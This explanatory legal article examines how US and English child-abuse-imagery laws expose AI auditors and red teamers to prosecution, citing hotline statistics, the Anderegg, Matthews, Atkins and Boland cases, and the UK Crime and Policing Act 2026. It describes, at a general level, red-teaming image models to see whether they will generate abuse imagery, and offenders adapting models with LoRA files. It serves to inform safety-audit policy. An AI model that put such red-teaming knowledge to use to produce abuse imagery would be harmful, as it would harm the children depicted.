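# Legal protection for AI auditors who must handle prohibited or dangerous material

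## What do AI auditors need to examine, and why can the law forbid it?

In an AI audit, a person or body outside the company that developed an AI system examines what went into the system and what it can produce. Most of this work raises no criminal-law problem, but some does. A dataset gathered from the web may contain photographs that it is a crime to possess, and testing whether an image generator can produce such pictures may itself produce them. A thorough auditor can therefore commit the offence that the audit was meant to help prevent.

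Auditors of training data examine the files a model learned from. Developers often collect these files from the open internet with little cleaning, and researchers have found images of child sexual abuse in datasets used to train popular models. Auditors want to know whether the data contains such images, how many there are, and whether the developer's filters caught them.

An audit of capabilities checks what the finished model can do. The usual method is red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system do what it should not. This second audit is needed even when the dataset is clean, because a model can combine things it learned separately. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, trained image models on pictures of blonde people and, separately, pictures of people in eyeglasses. The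 models could then generate pictures of blonde people in eyeglasses, though the training data contained none. Similarly, a model trained on innocent pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to combine the two.

University researchers and nonprofits do much of the published auditing work. Developers also hire contractors to red-team models before release, and some governments have set up institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, to test models.

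Developers can check their own systems, and many do, but they usually disclose only a general description of their safeguards. For child sexual abuse material, Kale and colleagues found that developers report either testing harmless stand-ins or not testing at all. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* points out that the UK does not require companies to test for this material before release or to share what they find. Companies' internal checks also cannot cover a large part of the field, because most AI-generated abuse imagery comes from open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. The sites that host modified versions do not always assess them. Outsiders who want to fill these gaps depend on companies' cooperation, but *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, the website that accompanies a paper by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, notes that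 companies may have little incentive to give the access such studies need.

### The material and the hotlines

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is images or video that depict the sexual abuse of a child. AI-generated CSAM is CSAM made or altered with an AI model, whether or not a real child appears in it. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is intimate imagery of an adult, made or shared without that person's consent. According to *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), NCII legally requires a real, identifiable person and depends on whether that person consented, whereas a child can never consent and some legal definitions of CSAM cover a wholly invented child.

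The law on CSAM is severe because each copy of an image prolongs the harm to the child in it, a concern that applies to auditors too. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* describes one child whose images have circulated for 20 years and have appeared more than 1.4 million times in files sent to NCMEC. Synthetic images also have victims, because offenders adapt models using photographs of real abuse and alter ordinary pictures of children they know.

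The two most important hotlines here are the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the US and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in the UK. A hotline is a body entitled by law, or by agreement with the authorities, to receive and assess reports of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). NCMEC runs the CyberTipline, to which US companies must report CSAM once they become aware of it on their services. The IWF does comparable work. Both keep hash lists, which contain short codes computed from images already judged illegal, so that a company can search for known images without holding copies.

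### What the report totals count

The IWF's figures are easier to interpret because its analysts judge the material against UK law. In 2025 they assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as criminal, compared with 13 videos and a few thousand images the year before. Of these, 4,586 were still images, which the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* puts at 1% of all the abuse images the organisation acted on that year. The number is growing quickly. The IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 alone, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed...* (2026). These counts depend partly on where the analysts looked.

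NCMEC counts reports, most of which come from companies, and the published figures for AI-related reports conflict. Kale and colleagues give 7,000 for "2023-2024", but that is a mislabeled count for the first half of 2024. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a "wake-up call"* (2025) lists 6,835 reports for January to June 2024, and its *Generative AI (GAI)* page lists 4,700 for 2023 and 67,000 for all of 2024. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society in January 2026, also gives 67,000 for 2024.

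The 2025 figures had a worse fault, because the reporting form had a single box marked "Generative AI" for very different things. Pfefferkorn explains that companies ticked it for a generated picture, a user's text request, or an old photograph found in a training dataset. When NCMEC reported 440,419 AI-related reports for the first half of that year, many readers took the number to mean a surge in generated images. Amazon had filed some 380,000 reports in those six months after scanning web data before training its models, and by its own account none concerned AI-generated material.

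NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), its first count for the whole of 2025, gave 1.5 million AI-related reports, of which 1.1 million came from Amazon and contained nothing the police could act on. Amazon then had people review the flagged files. In a letter to the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) wrote that only 4,376 of the 1,098,047 suspected instances were CSAM. It withdrew the rest. NCMEC's page on generative AI now gives a total of more than 400,000 for 2025, although its annual CyberTipline report still shows 1.5 million. The corrected total breaks down as follows.

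| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| CSAM that companies said they had found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ |
| Users attempting to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ |
| Users applying AI to a CSAM file without a text prompt | 145,000+ |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |
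| A link to AI, with too little information to say what it was | 200,000+ |

The 12,000 training-data reports come from a count that excluded Amazon, so Amazon's 4,376 confirmed images are probably additional. Only the 7,000 reports in the second row clearly concern users who had made or possessed generated images. NCMEC adds the next two rows to reach 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" such material, but some attempts may have failed, and the reports do not show how many new images were made. About half of all the reports cannot be classified. NCMEC's count of files is more reliable. Between 2023 and 2025, its staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted them had marked about 11,000.

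The 2024 total of 67,000 may have the same weakness. Amazon's AI account filed 30,759 reports that year, and if most had the same box ticked, training-data scans would account for nearly half of the total. Amazon's published review covers only 2025.

Amazon's scan was in effect a developer's audit of its own training data. It produced about 250 false alarms for every real image, and human reviewers had to tell them apart. An independent auditor who ran the same scan would have had no clear legal right to open any of the million matches.

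### Three different barriers

The first obstacle for an auditor can be that the material is illegal to hold or make. CSAM is the clearest case, since the offences generally apply whatever the person's purpose. Laws on NCII vary more. England and Wales criminalise creating it, while US federal law punishes distributing it but leaves creation and possession to the states.

States also restrict information for security reasons. To judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is dangerously accurate, an auditor needs someone who knows the right answer, which may be classified. Governments have a process for clearing people to see classified information, though clearance can be difficult to get. They do not ordinarily give private researchers similar permission to hold CSAM. Some countries also restrict possession of terrorist manuals.

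A developer's terms of use may also forbid users to probe its safeguards, extract its data or test for prohibited outputs. The developer may sue anyone who tries, or close their account.

Some companies have offered researchers a safe harbor, a promise that testing within stated conditions will not lead to liability. Such a promise can address only this last barrier. A developer can waive its own rights, and where an offence depends on lack of permission, as computer-intrusion offences usually do, its consent may also remove the criminal risk. But it cannot promise that prosecutors will not bring charges, consent on behalf of the person shown in an intimate image, or declassify a document. It can do even less about CSAM, because it generally has no lawful access of its own to pass on. If a company invites an academic to test whether its image service will produce CSAM, and it does, the academic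 will keep the account but will still have created an illegal image.

### Who may lawfully do what

Kale and colleagues summarize the legal position in a table covering four groups. The table focuses mainly on the United States and simplifies the law, but it shows where the difficulty is.

| | General public | AI developers and providers | Hotlines | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May access CSAM | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
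| May access hashes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| May train a model on CSAM | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| May generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

The table has no column for independent auditors. Unless they work with one of the other groups, they have the same access as the general public, which may not even use the hash lists. Developers know the most about how the models work, but they can use the hashes and little else. Their exceptions cover such things as extracting numerical features from CSAM already detected on their own platforms to train a detector. Anything more direct requires a partnership with a hotline or the police.

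Hotlines are allowed to hold the images and can give other institutions limited, secure access to build detection tools. But they are not allowed to generate CSAM, so they cannot directly test whether a model can. Only law enforcement has a "yes" in every row. Kale and colleagues observe that police forces may lack the budget or technical expertise for the work, and their first task is to find children and offenders.

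The law therefore bars most of the people best equipped to audit a model for this capability, and those it permits often lack the means to do so. Kale and colleagues call the restrictions "ethical and necessary", but ask for a way for vetted institutions to carry out limited, secure evaluations.

### Forms of legal protection

A legislature or prosecutor who wanted to allow such audits could choose among several legal forms. Their names are often used loosely, but the forms leave an auditor with different amounts of risk.

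- An exemption takes specified conduct outside the offence, so that a person who meets its terms has done nothing forbidden.
- A defence leaves the conduct within the offence but makes the person not guilty if certain facts hold, and often the accused must prove them.
- An immunity bars a prosecution or a lawsuit against a protected person, even where the conduct would otherwise give rise to liability.
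- A licence is permission that an authority gives in advance to a particular person or body, usually on conditions, and can withdraw.
- A policy of not prosecuting is a prosecutor's statement about how to use discretion, and it leaves the law itself unchanged.

Legal protections differ in how much certainty they give an auditor before the work begins. A licence holder can show a document that authorises the work. Someone who relies on a defence may eventually be acquitted, but may first be arrested, have equipment seized, and have to explain the work to the authorities and an employer. A policy of not prosecuting can change with the government, and it does not ordinarily bind other prosecutors or prevent a victim from suing.

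Real schemes mix these forms. The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 contains what Mai and colleagues call a "technology testing defence", but it protects only organisations the government has authorised beforehand, so it works much like a licence. The defence was not yet in operation when they wrote, and they found no comparable protection in the United States.

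## Which acts do the laws on child abuse imagery forbid an auditor?

Under both US federal law and the law of England and Wales, an auditor commits an offence each time they knowingly download, keep, open or forward a photograph of real child abuse, unless a narrow defence applies. The two systems differ more over abuse pictures of children who do not exist, and over AI models specialised to make such pictures. The table gives the main rule for each act and the prison terms for a first offence.

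| Act | US federal law | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading a photograph of real abuse | Crime, 5 to 20 years | Crime, up to 10 years |
| Storing it | Crime, up to 10 years, or 20 if the child is prepubescent or under 12 | Crime, up to 5 years |
| Opening it without saving a copy | Crime if the person meant to view it, same terms as storing | Crime, up to 10 years |
| Sending it to a colleague | Crime, 5 to 20 years | Crime, up to 10 years |
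| Generating an image of an invented child | Crime if the image is obscene, 5 to 20 years | Crime if it looks like a photograph, up to 10 years; if it does not, keeping it can be a crime, up to 3 years |
| Holding a model specialised for such images | No federal offence aimed at it | Crime, up to 5 years, once a 2026 provision is in force |

### Downloading, viewing and sharing

Section 2252 of title 18 of the US Code (18 U.S.C. § 2252) makes it a federal crime to knowingly transport, receive, distribute or possess images whose production involved a real minor in sexually explicit conduct. It has no exception for research, and an attempt carries the same penalty as the completed act.

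Section 2252A covers a similar list of acts, but applies them to "child pornography", the older legal term for CSAM. Section 2256 defines that term to include:

- an image whose production involved a real minor in sexually explicit conduct
- a computer image that a viewer could not distinguish from one of a real minor in such conduct
- an image that someone has altered so that an identifiable minor appears to take part.

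Prosecutors can use either section for a photograph of real abuse. A download normally counts as receipt as well as possession. Possession has no minimum sentence, but receipt has a minimum of five years.

In 2008 Congress extended the possession offence to anyone who "knowingly accesses with intent to view" child abuse imagery. A developer therefore cannot make an audit lawful by keeping the files on its own machines and letting the auditor view them remotely.

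The word "knowingly" does protect some people. An academic who downloads a huge web dataset with no reason to suspect that it contains abuse images does not knowingly possess them. But if the academic then scans the dataset and the software flags particular files as known CSAM, it becomes much harder to plead ignorance, because the audit itself can supply the knowledge that the offence requires.

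In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to take, make, distribute or show an indecent photograph of a child, and a 1988 Act makes it an offence simply to possess one. The courts interpret "making" broadly to include deliberately downloading a file or opening it on a screen, because this creates a new copy. The person must know that the file is, or is likely to be, an indecent image of a child. An auditor who opens a suspect file to examine it can therefore commit an offence with a maximum sentence of ten years. The defence of "legitimate reason", which judges have read narrowly, covers possessing or showing an image but not making one.

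An auditor who sends a suspect file to a colleague for a second opinion commits the further offence of distributing it, and the colleague who accepts it commits the offence of receiving it. In England, even showing the colleague the file on a screen is an offence. This is awkward for research, because researchers usually check doubtful judgments with a second reviewer.

### The defence for fewer than three images

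One defence in US law might seem to suit a careful auditor. Until 1998, the possession offence in section 2252 applied only to people with three or more prohibited items. Congress then lowered the threshold to one and added this defence for people with fewer than three.

To use the section 2252 defence, the accused must have acted "promptly and in good faith". They must either have taken reasonable steps to destroy each image, or have reported the matter to a law enforcement agency and given that agency access. They must not have kept any image, or let anyone other than law enforcement see one. Section 2252A has a similar defence, as PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2252A* summarises it, and so does section 1466A, which deals with obscene images. Section 2252 counts "matters", such as books, films or other items that contain images, while the other two sections count the images. The accused might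 argue that a disk holding many pictures is one matter, but a prosecutor could avoid that argument by charging under section 2252A.

The defence suits someone who comes across an image or two by accident and gets rid of them. An audit of training data can easily find more than two, and Amazon's scan of its web data found thousands.

Even an auditor who found exactly two images would lose the defence if she showed them to a colleague to confirm the software's classification, or kept them so that the developer could check her findings. Under the wording of the statute, she might also lose it by giving them to a hotline that is not a law enforcement agency. If she destroyed them at once, she would have only her notes to support her report.

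The defence also applies only to possession (including access with intent to view). An auditor who downloaded a dataset cannot use it against a charge of receiving the files, or of distributing them if she sent them on. Someone who tests an image generator cannot use the defence against a charge of producing an obscene image, even if the test produced only one and they deleted it within seconds.

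### Why providers are in a different position

In the US, section 2258A requires "providers" to report CSAM to NCMEC's CyberTipline. Providers are companies that offer electronic communication services or remote computing services, such as email, messaging or cloud storage. The section does not require them to search for CSAM, so it does not oblige a developer to scan its training data.

The REPORT Act of 2024 requires providers to report child sex trafficking and online enticement as well. It also raised the fines for knowingly failing to report, up to $1 million for a large provider that does so more than once. Providers must now keep the contents of a report for one year, instead of 90 days, so that investigators can obtain them. They may keep them longer to reduce the spread of online child sexual exploitation.

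A related provision, section 2258B, bars most lawsuits and criminal charges arising from this reporting and preservation, unless the provider acted recklessly or with malice. Providers can therefore hold files that others could be prosecuted for possessing.

An outside auditor is not usually a provider. A university team that finds CSAM in a dataset may report it to NCMEC voluntarily, but it has no legal basis for keeping the files for a year and lacks a provider's protection from prosecution. A contractor acting as a provider's agent may share some of that protection, but the protection covers reporting and preserving what the provider has found. An auditor who works as the company's agent is also not very independent of it.

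### Generating an image in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, generally protects an AI image of child sexual abuse if the child is wholly invented and the image is not obscene. Summaries of the law often state too broadly that generating any AI image of child sexual abuse is a federal crime.

The reason lies in a series of Supreme Court decisions, which a federal appeals court reviewed in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (reproduced by Law.co, 2026). In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Court allowed states to ban the sale of CSAM whether or not it was obscene. It reasoned that the pictures are a permanent record of a child's abuse, that their circulation adds to the harm, and that selling them gives people a motive to make more. In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to computer-generated images that merely appeared to show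 a minor.

In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down that extension because no child is abused in making a wholly virtual image. The Court rejected the government's arguments that offenders could use such images to seduce children, that the images encouraged paedophiles to offend, that a ban would help shrink the market for real CSAM, and that prosecutors would otherwise struggle to prove that a picture was real. It did not rule on altered pictures of real children, which it said "implicate the interests of real children".

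Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003. The Act narrowed the definition in section 2256, which now covers a computer image of an invented child only if it is "indistinguishable" from one of a real minor. Under section 2252A, a person charged over such an image can avoid conviction by proving that its production involved no real minor, but this defence does not apply to altered images of an identifiable child. The Act also created a separate offence, section 1466A, which is the most likely to affect someone testing an image generator.

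Section 1466A of the U.S. Code, *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*, applies to a picture "of any kind", including a drawing or cartoon, even if the child does not exist. A person who knowingly produces, receives or distributes an obscene picture of a minor in sexually explicit conduct faces 5 to 20 years in prison, whether or not they intended to share it. The offense must have some connection with interstate or foreign commerce, but this requirement is easy to meet. In the *Anderegg* case, prosecutors planned to show that the laptop had crossed state lines and that the accused had downloaded the software from the internet.

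Whether an image is obscene depends on a test from *Miller v. California* (1973), which has three parts, all of which must be met:

- an average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest, meaning a shameful or unhealthy interest in sex
- the work shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way
- the work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

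Mai and colleagues point out that obscenity is a judgment about context and can't be determined from the image alone. It is hard for an auditor to know in advance whether a test will break the law, because community standards vary from place to place and a jury applies them afterwards. An auditor could argue that a picture made in a serious study has scientific value, but the legal test concerns the value of the work itself, which a good purpose does not necessarily provide. A realistic image of explicit abuse would probably be obscene in most courtrooms. Another branch of Section 1466A covers certain graphic images that lack serious value. It does not mention obscenity, and *Ashcroft* casts doubt on its use against images that are not obscene.

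It may also be difficult to show that a generated child is wholly invented. In a study discussed by Mai and colleagues, Shahreza and Marcel examined six systems that generate synthetic faces and found that some faces matched real people in the training data. A computed similarity score was not enough to establish a match, because human reviewers found some matches where no face was visible and disagreed about others. An auditor relying on the constitutional protection for virtual images would face the same uncertainty about whether the child in a test image matches a real one.

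Even a test that the model passes carries some risk, because section 1466A covers attempts. If an auditor asks for an illegal image and the model refuses, a prosecutor might still say that the auditor tried to produce one. The auditor could reasonably reply that the intent was to confirm that the safeguards worked, but would be making that argument as a defendant.

### The 2026 ruling on private possession

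In August 2026, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit decided *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*. The government alleged that Anderegg, a software engineer, used an image generator on his own laptop to make hundreds of realistic images of children, many of them sexually explicit, and sent such material to a minor (Lee, 2026). Prosecutors charged him under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with transferring them to someone under 16. They conceded that the images showed no real child.

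The appeal concerned only the possession charge. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. It later ruled, in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), that this freedom does not extend to CSAM showing real children, because protecting them justifies a ban even in the home. The Seventh Circuit applied *Stanley* to obscene images of children who do not exist, because the Supreme Court had already rejected in *Ashcroft* the government's reasons for treating such images like real CSAM. The judges therefore upheld the dismissal of the possession charge, but expressed misgivings about applying a 2002 decision to present-day technology.

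The ruling is of little use to auditors. The charges of production, distribution and transfer remain, so a person who generates an obscene image at home may be entitled to keep it and still face at least five years in prison for making it. The ruling also concerns possession in the home, so auditors cannot rely on it for material on a university server or a company's cloud account. It does not cover images of real children.

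The decision is binding precedent only in the federal courts of Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. The Eighth Circuit, which covers several neighbouring states, has upheld a man's conviction for receiving obscene anime images under section 1466A, in an opinion reproduced in a Supreme Court filing (2026). The two decisions are compatible, because the first concerns possession and the second receipt, but together they show that the protection is narrow.

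The ruling in *Anderegg* may also be temporary. Two of the three judges wrote separately to ask the Supreme Court for guidance, and *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026) does the same. The judges mentioned an argument the government had not made, which is that demand for AI-generated images might increase demand for real ones as training material, since researchers have found real CSAM in the data used to train image generators. If the government could prove that, it would have a version of the market argument that the Supreme Court accepted in *Osborne*. An auditor's evidence about training data could therefore help settle whether the images a model produces are protected speech.

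### Generating an image in England and Wales

In English law, an image can be illegal without being obscene or showing a real child. The 1978 Act applies the same offences to indecent photographs and "pseudo-photographs" of children. The Home Office factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, published in May 2026, explains that a pseudo-photograph is any image that looks like a photograph, however someone made it, including with AI. If the main impression is that the person shown is a child, the law treats it as an image of a child, even if some physical features are those of an adult. The threshold of indecency is also fairly low, since Mai and colleagues note that it covers erotic poses as well as sexual acts.

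The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers images that do not look like photographs, such as cartoons, drawings and obviously artificial AI pictures. It makes it an offence to possess a "prohibited image" of a child. The content has to be worse than for a pseudo-photograph. The image must be pornographic, must also be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and must show certain sexual acts or focus on the child's genitals or anal region. An auditor who generates such an image and stores it as a test result may commit the possession offence, even if no offence covers generating it.

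English law has no counterpart to the right that Anderegg successfully claimed. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026), a comparison written for forensic investigators, traces that right to a constitutional structure that the UK does not have. For an auditor in England, the law is therefore clearer but more restrictive. The auditor need not guess what a local jury would consider obscene, because a realistic indecent image is illegal to make, wherever they make it and whether or not they keep it.

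### Holding a specialised model

Auditors may also want to study models that offenders have adapted. Many of these models use LoRA adapters, small add-on files that specialise a model without retraining all of it. The adapters circulate separately from the models, so an auditor can collect them without generating anything.

In England and Wales, section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images or helping to create them. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing, which the Act calls a "CSA image-generator". A thing can be a program, information in electronic form or a service, so a model adapter qualifies. The maximum sentence is five years. UK nationals and organisations can commit the offence abroad, and directors and managers can be personally liable if their organisation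 commits it with their consent or connivance.

The offence depends on what the tool was made or adapted for. Mai and colleagues read it as covering only tools produced with the intention of creating CSAM, not every tool that can create it. The Home Office also states that it will not criminalise AI developers. An auditor who downloads a general-purpose image model should therefore be safe, even if its safeguards turn out to be weak. But it may be hard to tell which tools are covered. Mai and colleagues give the example of investigators who seize several components that can together produce abuse images, though none is clearly an abuse generator by itself. They found no prosecutions so far that show how a court would handle such a case.

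The Act has several built-in defences, which the accused must prove:

- someone sent them the generator without a request, and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time
- they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, that the thing was a CSA image-generator
- they acted for the purpose of preventing, detecting or investigating crime, or for criminal proceedings, in any part of the world
- they belonged to one of the UK's three main intelligence agencies and acted for its functions
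- they worked for Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, or assisted it, and acted for the purposes of its online safety functions.

The first two defences offer little help to an auditor who searches for suspicious adapters, because someone who picks out a file whose description suggests abuse has cause to suspect what it is. The crime prevention defence is more promising. Its wording is not limited to the police, and a study meant to stop offenders using a model could plausibly qualify. But it would be a risky basis for a research programme, because nobody can know how broadly a court will read it until someone has been tried. Assisting Ofcom is a safer defence, but it covers only work that serves the regulator's functions.

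None of these defences would cover the next step, running the model. They apply to the image-generator offence, while any image the model produces falls under the 1978 or 2009 Act and its defences. The separate defence for authorised testers in section 111 is meant to fill part of this gap.

Internet services have more protection than auditors. A site that stores an illegal generator uploaded by a user commits no offence if it did not know what the file was and removed it promptly on finding out. An auditor who knowingly copied the same file from the site would not have this exemption.

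Section 72 did not take effect when the Act became law, and the UK government's legislation website still marked it as "prospective" (not in force) in late August 2026. According to the Home Office factsheet, models fine-tuned to make CSAM are "not currently illegal" in the UK, although the images they produce are illegal.

An auditor who collects the guides that offenders exchange, to understand how they specialise models, may also break the law. It is already an offence in England and Wales to possess a guide to sexually abusing children, and the 2026 Act extends that offence to guides for making AI-generated abuse images. US federal law has no equivalent offence and none aimed at specialised models, though some states have begun to legislate. Tennessee, for example, now punishes people who knowingly possess tools designed to create CSAM.

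### Whether a model's weights count as an image

Some models may already be illegal under the older offences. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. If a court decided that they contain an image of abuse, holding the model would count as possessing that image.

The wording of the law gives this idea some support. Section 1466A defines a visual depiction to include stored data that is "capable of conversion into a visual image". Mai and colleagues cite similar language in guidance from the US Department of Justice and from Ofcom. Such rules stop an offender from avoiding a possession charge by storing pictures in another format, such as a zip file.

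A model's weights differ from a zip file, which gives back exactly the pictures that someone put into it. The weights encode general patterns learned from all of the training data, and most of what the model produces is new. Mai and colleagues therefore suggest that the technical question is whether anyone can recover a specific image from the weights, which they describe as unresolved.

Evidence from ordinary image models suggests that training images can be recovered, but only rarely. Carlini and colleagues looked for near copies of 350,000 of the most duplicated images in a training dataset and found 109, or about one in 3,200. The rate for the whole dataset is probably lower, since models are more likely to memorise duplicated images. But some abuse images circulate in very large numbers, and those would be the most likely to be memorised if they got into the training data.

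The case for treating weights as images may be stronger for specialised adapters. People often train them on a handful of pictures, and a small model trained repeatedly on a few examples tends to retain more about each. Mai and colleagues cite research that partly reconstructed training images of a person from an adapter's weights alone. But they also note that most work on memorisation has examined language models and general-purpose image generators, and that no one has systematically measured how reliably images can be recovered from adapters. Debates over privacy and copyright suggest limiting the case further, by counting a model as containing an image only if the image is easy to recover.

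The British government seems to have assumed that weights are not images, since otherwise many of the models that section 72 targets would already have been illegal. A court is not bound by that assumption, and a ruling that weights can be images could affect far more people than those who adapt models to produce abuse imagery. If an audit then proved that a popular open model had memorised an abuse image, anyone who read the findings and kept the model could be found to possess that image knowingly.

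## Has a research purpose ever protected anyone in court?

In *United States of America v. Lawrence Charles Matthews* (2000), the Fourth Circuit wrote that it could find no case in which a court had held that putting CSAM to a good use made it lawful. English law is more open to the argument, because it accepts a "legitimate reason" as a defence to possession, and judges have given lighter sentences to people they believed were doing research. But an AI auditor could not count on an acquittal in either country.

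### A journalist's research in the United States

Lawrence Matthews had worked as a broadcast reporter for more than 25 years and won a Peabody Award. In 1995 he made a radio series about CSAM on the internet and contacted the FBI about what he had seen. He then went freelance and, by his account, kept investigating. In the second half of 1996 the FBI documented about 160 abuse photographs that he had sent or received online. Matthews said traffickers would not talk to him unless he sent them images to show he was not a police officer.

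Prosecutors charged Matthews under section 2252, and the trial judge barred any evidence of a journalistic motive. Matthews pleaded guilty to one count of receiving CSAM and one of sending it, but kept his right to appeal. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, upheld the conviction.

Matthews relied on the First Amendment. A work of serious value is not obscene, and he argued that a serious purpose should also protect a person who uses CSAM. The court rejected the comparison because the ban on CSAM protects the child in the picture, and a good newspaper article does not reduce the harm to that child. Obscenity law instead protects unwilling viewers, and the value of a work partly makes up for the offence to them. The judges left room for a constitutional defence only where a picture does not threaten the kind of harm that CSAM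 does, as with a clinical photograph in a medical textbook.

Matthews also argued that the crime required a bad motive. The court held that "knowingly" refers only to the facts, so it was enough that he knew the pictures were sexually explicit and showed minors. It cited an earlier case in which a small-town mayor sold crack cocaine and said he was running his own undercover investigation, and his purpose was no defence.

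Some American judges have been more sympathetic. In *Ferber*, Justice Stevens wrote that showing CSAM to scientists studying human behaviour could not be a crime, but no other Supreme Court justice joined his opinion. Federal trial courts later let an academic in Washington State (1992) and a psychiatrist in New York (1996) raise a research defence. Those rulings decided only what the defendants could argue, and the Fourth Circuit disagreed with them. The News Media & The Law (2000) reported that the Supreme Court declined to review Matthews's conviction.

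The trial judge said he would have reduced the sentence if Matthews had proved that he traded the images solely for an article, but Matthews could not prove it. Agents had found no notes on the subject in his home, and he had met an FBI agent while he was trading the images and had not mentioned it. He received 18 months, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Today's five-year minimum would normally rule out that sentence.

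### The English test of a legitimate reason

The leading case on whether research is a legitimate reason concerns Anthony Atkins, who had lectured in English literature at Bristol University. A magistrate convicted him on ten counts of possession after a four-day trial (Smith, 1999, *Child porn lecturer fined*). The magistrate did not believe he had been doing research. Atkins had to pay £3,350 in fines and costs and join the Sex Offenders Register.

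In the appeal, *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions; Goodland v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), the court held that what counts as a legitimate reason is purely a question of fact for the magistrate or jury. Gillespie points out in *The Fault Requirement of Indecent Photographs of Children* that it therefore does not matter whether the accused sincerely believes the research is legitimate. The accused must also prove the defence on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not.

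Lord Justice Simon Brown said the question in research cases is whether the defendant is a person with unhealthy interests pretending to do research or a genuine researcher with no alternative but to hold the material. He told courts to be sceptical. An honest researcher can still fail this test if there was another way to do the work.

The court quashed Atkins's conviction for possessing images that his web browser had automatically stored in a cache he did not know about. But it also confirmed that deliberately copying an image counts as "making" it, to which the legitimate reason defence does not apply. A prosecutor can therefore avoid an argument about research by charging someone who downloads an image with making it instead of possessing it.

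Christopher Bagley, a professor at Southampton University, admitted 16 charges of making indecent photographs after police seized 94 images that he said he had downloaded for research on child sexual abuse. The judge accepted this explanation after a two-day hearing, Times Higher Education reported, but said that Bagley had shown "arrogance and a certain naivety". Bagley still received a criminal conviction, with a three-year conditional discharge, which meant no punishment unless he offended again in that time.

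English law protects some people whose role requires them to handle indecent images of children. In 2003, Parliament added a defence to the offence of making such images, but the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, describes it as a defence for people working in the criminal justice system and the security services. Defence lawyers may also have access to the images for their professional duties. The Court of Appeal held that such access could not be criminal in any circumstances, according to *Crown Prosecution Service v LR* (2010), a case summary from the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association. Auditors have no such recognised role unless the government authorises them.

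### Altered photographs as court exhibits

Dean Boland, an Ohio lawyer and technology expert, testified in 2004 for people accused of possessing CSAM. He wanted to show that a viewer cannot tell whether a realistic image depicts a real child. He downloaded innocent stock photographs of two young girls, altered them to look like sexual abuse, and showed the originals and altered versions side by side in court. During an Oklahoma case the judge told him to delete the images, but he kept them and used them in two more cases. After an FBI investigation, he avoided a trial by admitting the offence and publishing an apology.

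The girls and their guardians then sued him. The trial judge ruled for Boland, saying it would be unfair to impose "crushing damages" on him for his testimony. The Sixth Circuit's *Doe Ex Rel. Lora v. Boland* (2011) reversed that ruling because Congress had written no exemption for expert witnesses. Witnesses have immunity for what they say in court, but not for crimes they commit while preparing exhibits. The trial judge then awarded each girl $150,000, the statutory minimum, and the Sixth Circuit's *Doe et al. v. Boland* (2012) upheld the award.

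The court accepted that Boland meant to help his clients and not to harm children. It held that he had harmed the girls anyway by creating and showing the pictures, although both sides agreed that neither girl knew the pictures existed. The girls did not have to prove actual loss.

The judges also described lawful ways he could have made his point. He could have combined innocent pictures into another innocent picture, or used images of adults or virtual children. Ohio exempts "bona fide" judicial purposes, but the Sixth Circuit found that the exemption did not help him, because these alternatives meant he had not needed to create the images.

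This case is the closest of the three to red teaming. Someone who gives an image editor a photograph of a real child, to test whether it will produce a sexual version, is using AI to do what Boland did by hand. If the editor produces one, the child may be able to sue the tester. The tester might be liable even if the picture never left the laboratory, since the Sixth Circuit thought it didn't matter that Boland had never shown his images outside a courtroom.

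### A researcher who keeps 40 flagged images

Suppose a university researcher scans an image dataset with a classifier that flags suspected CSAM. To learn how often the flags are wrong, she keeps 40 flagged images on an encrypted drive and opens each one. She finds that 30 show real abuse and 10 are false alarms. That suggests an error rate of 25%, but the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 40%. For a more precise estimate, she would have to keep more images, which would add to her legal risk.

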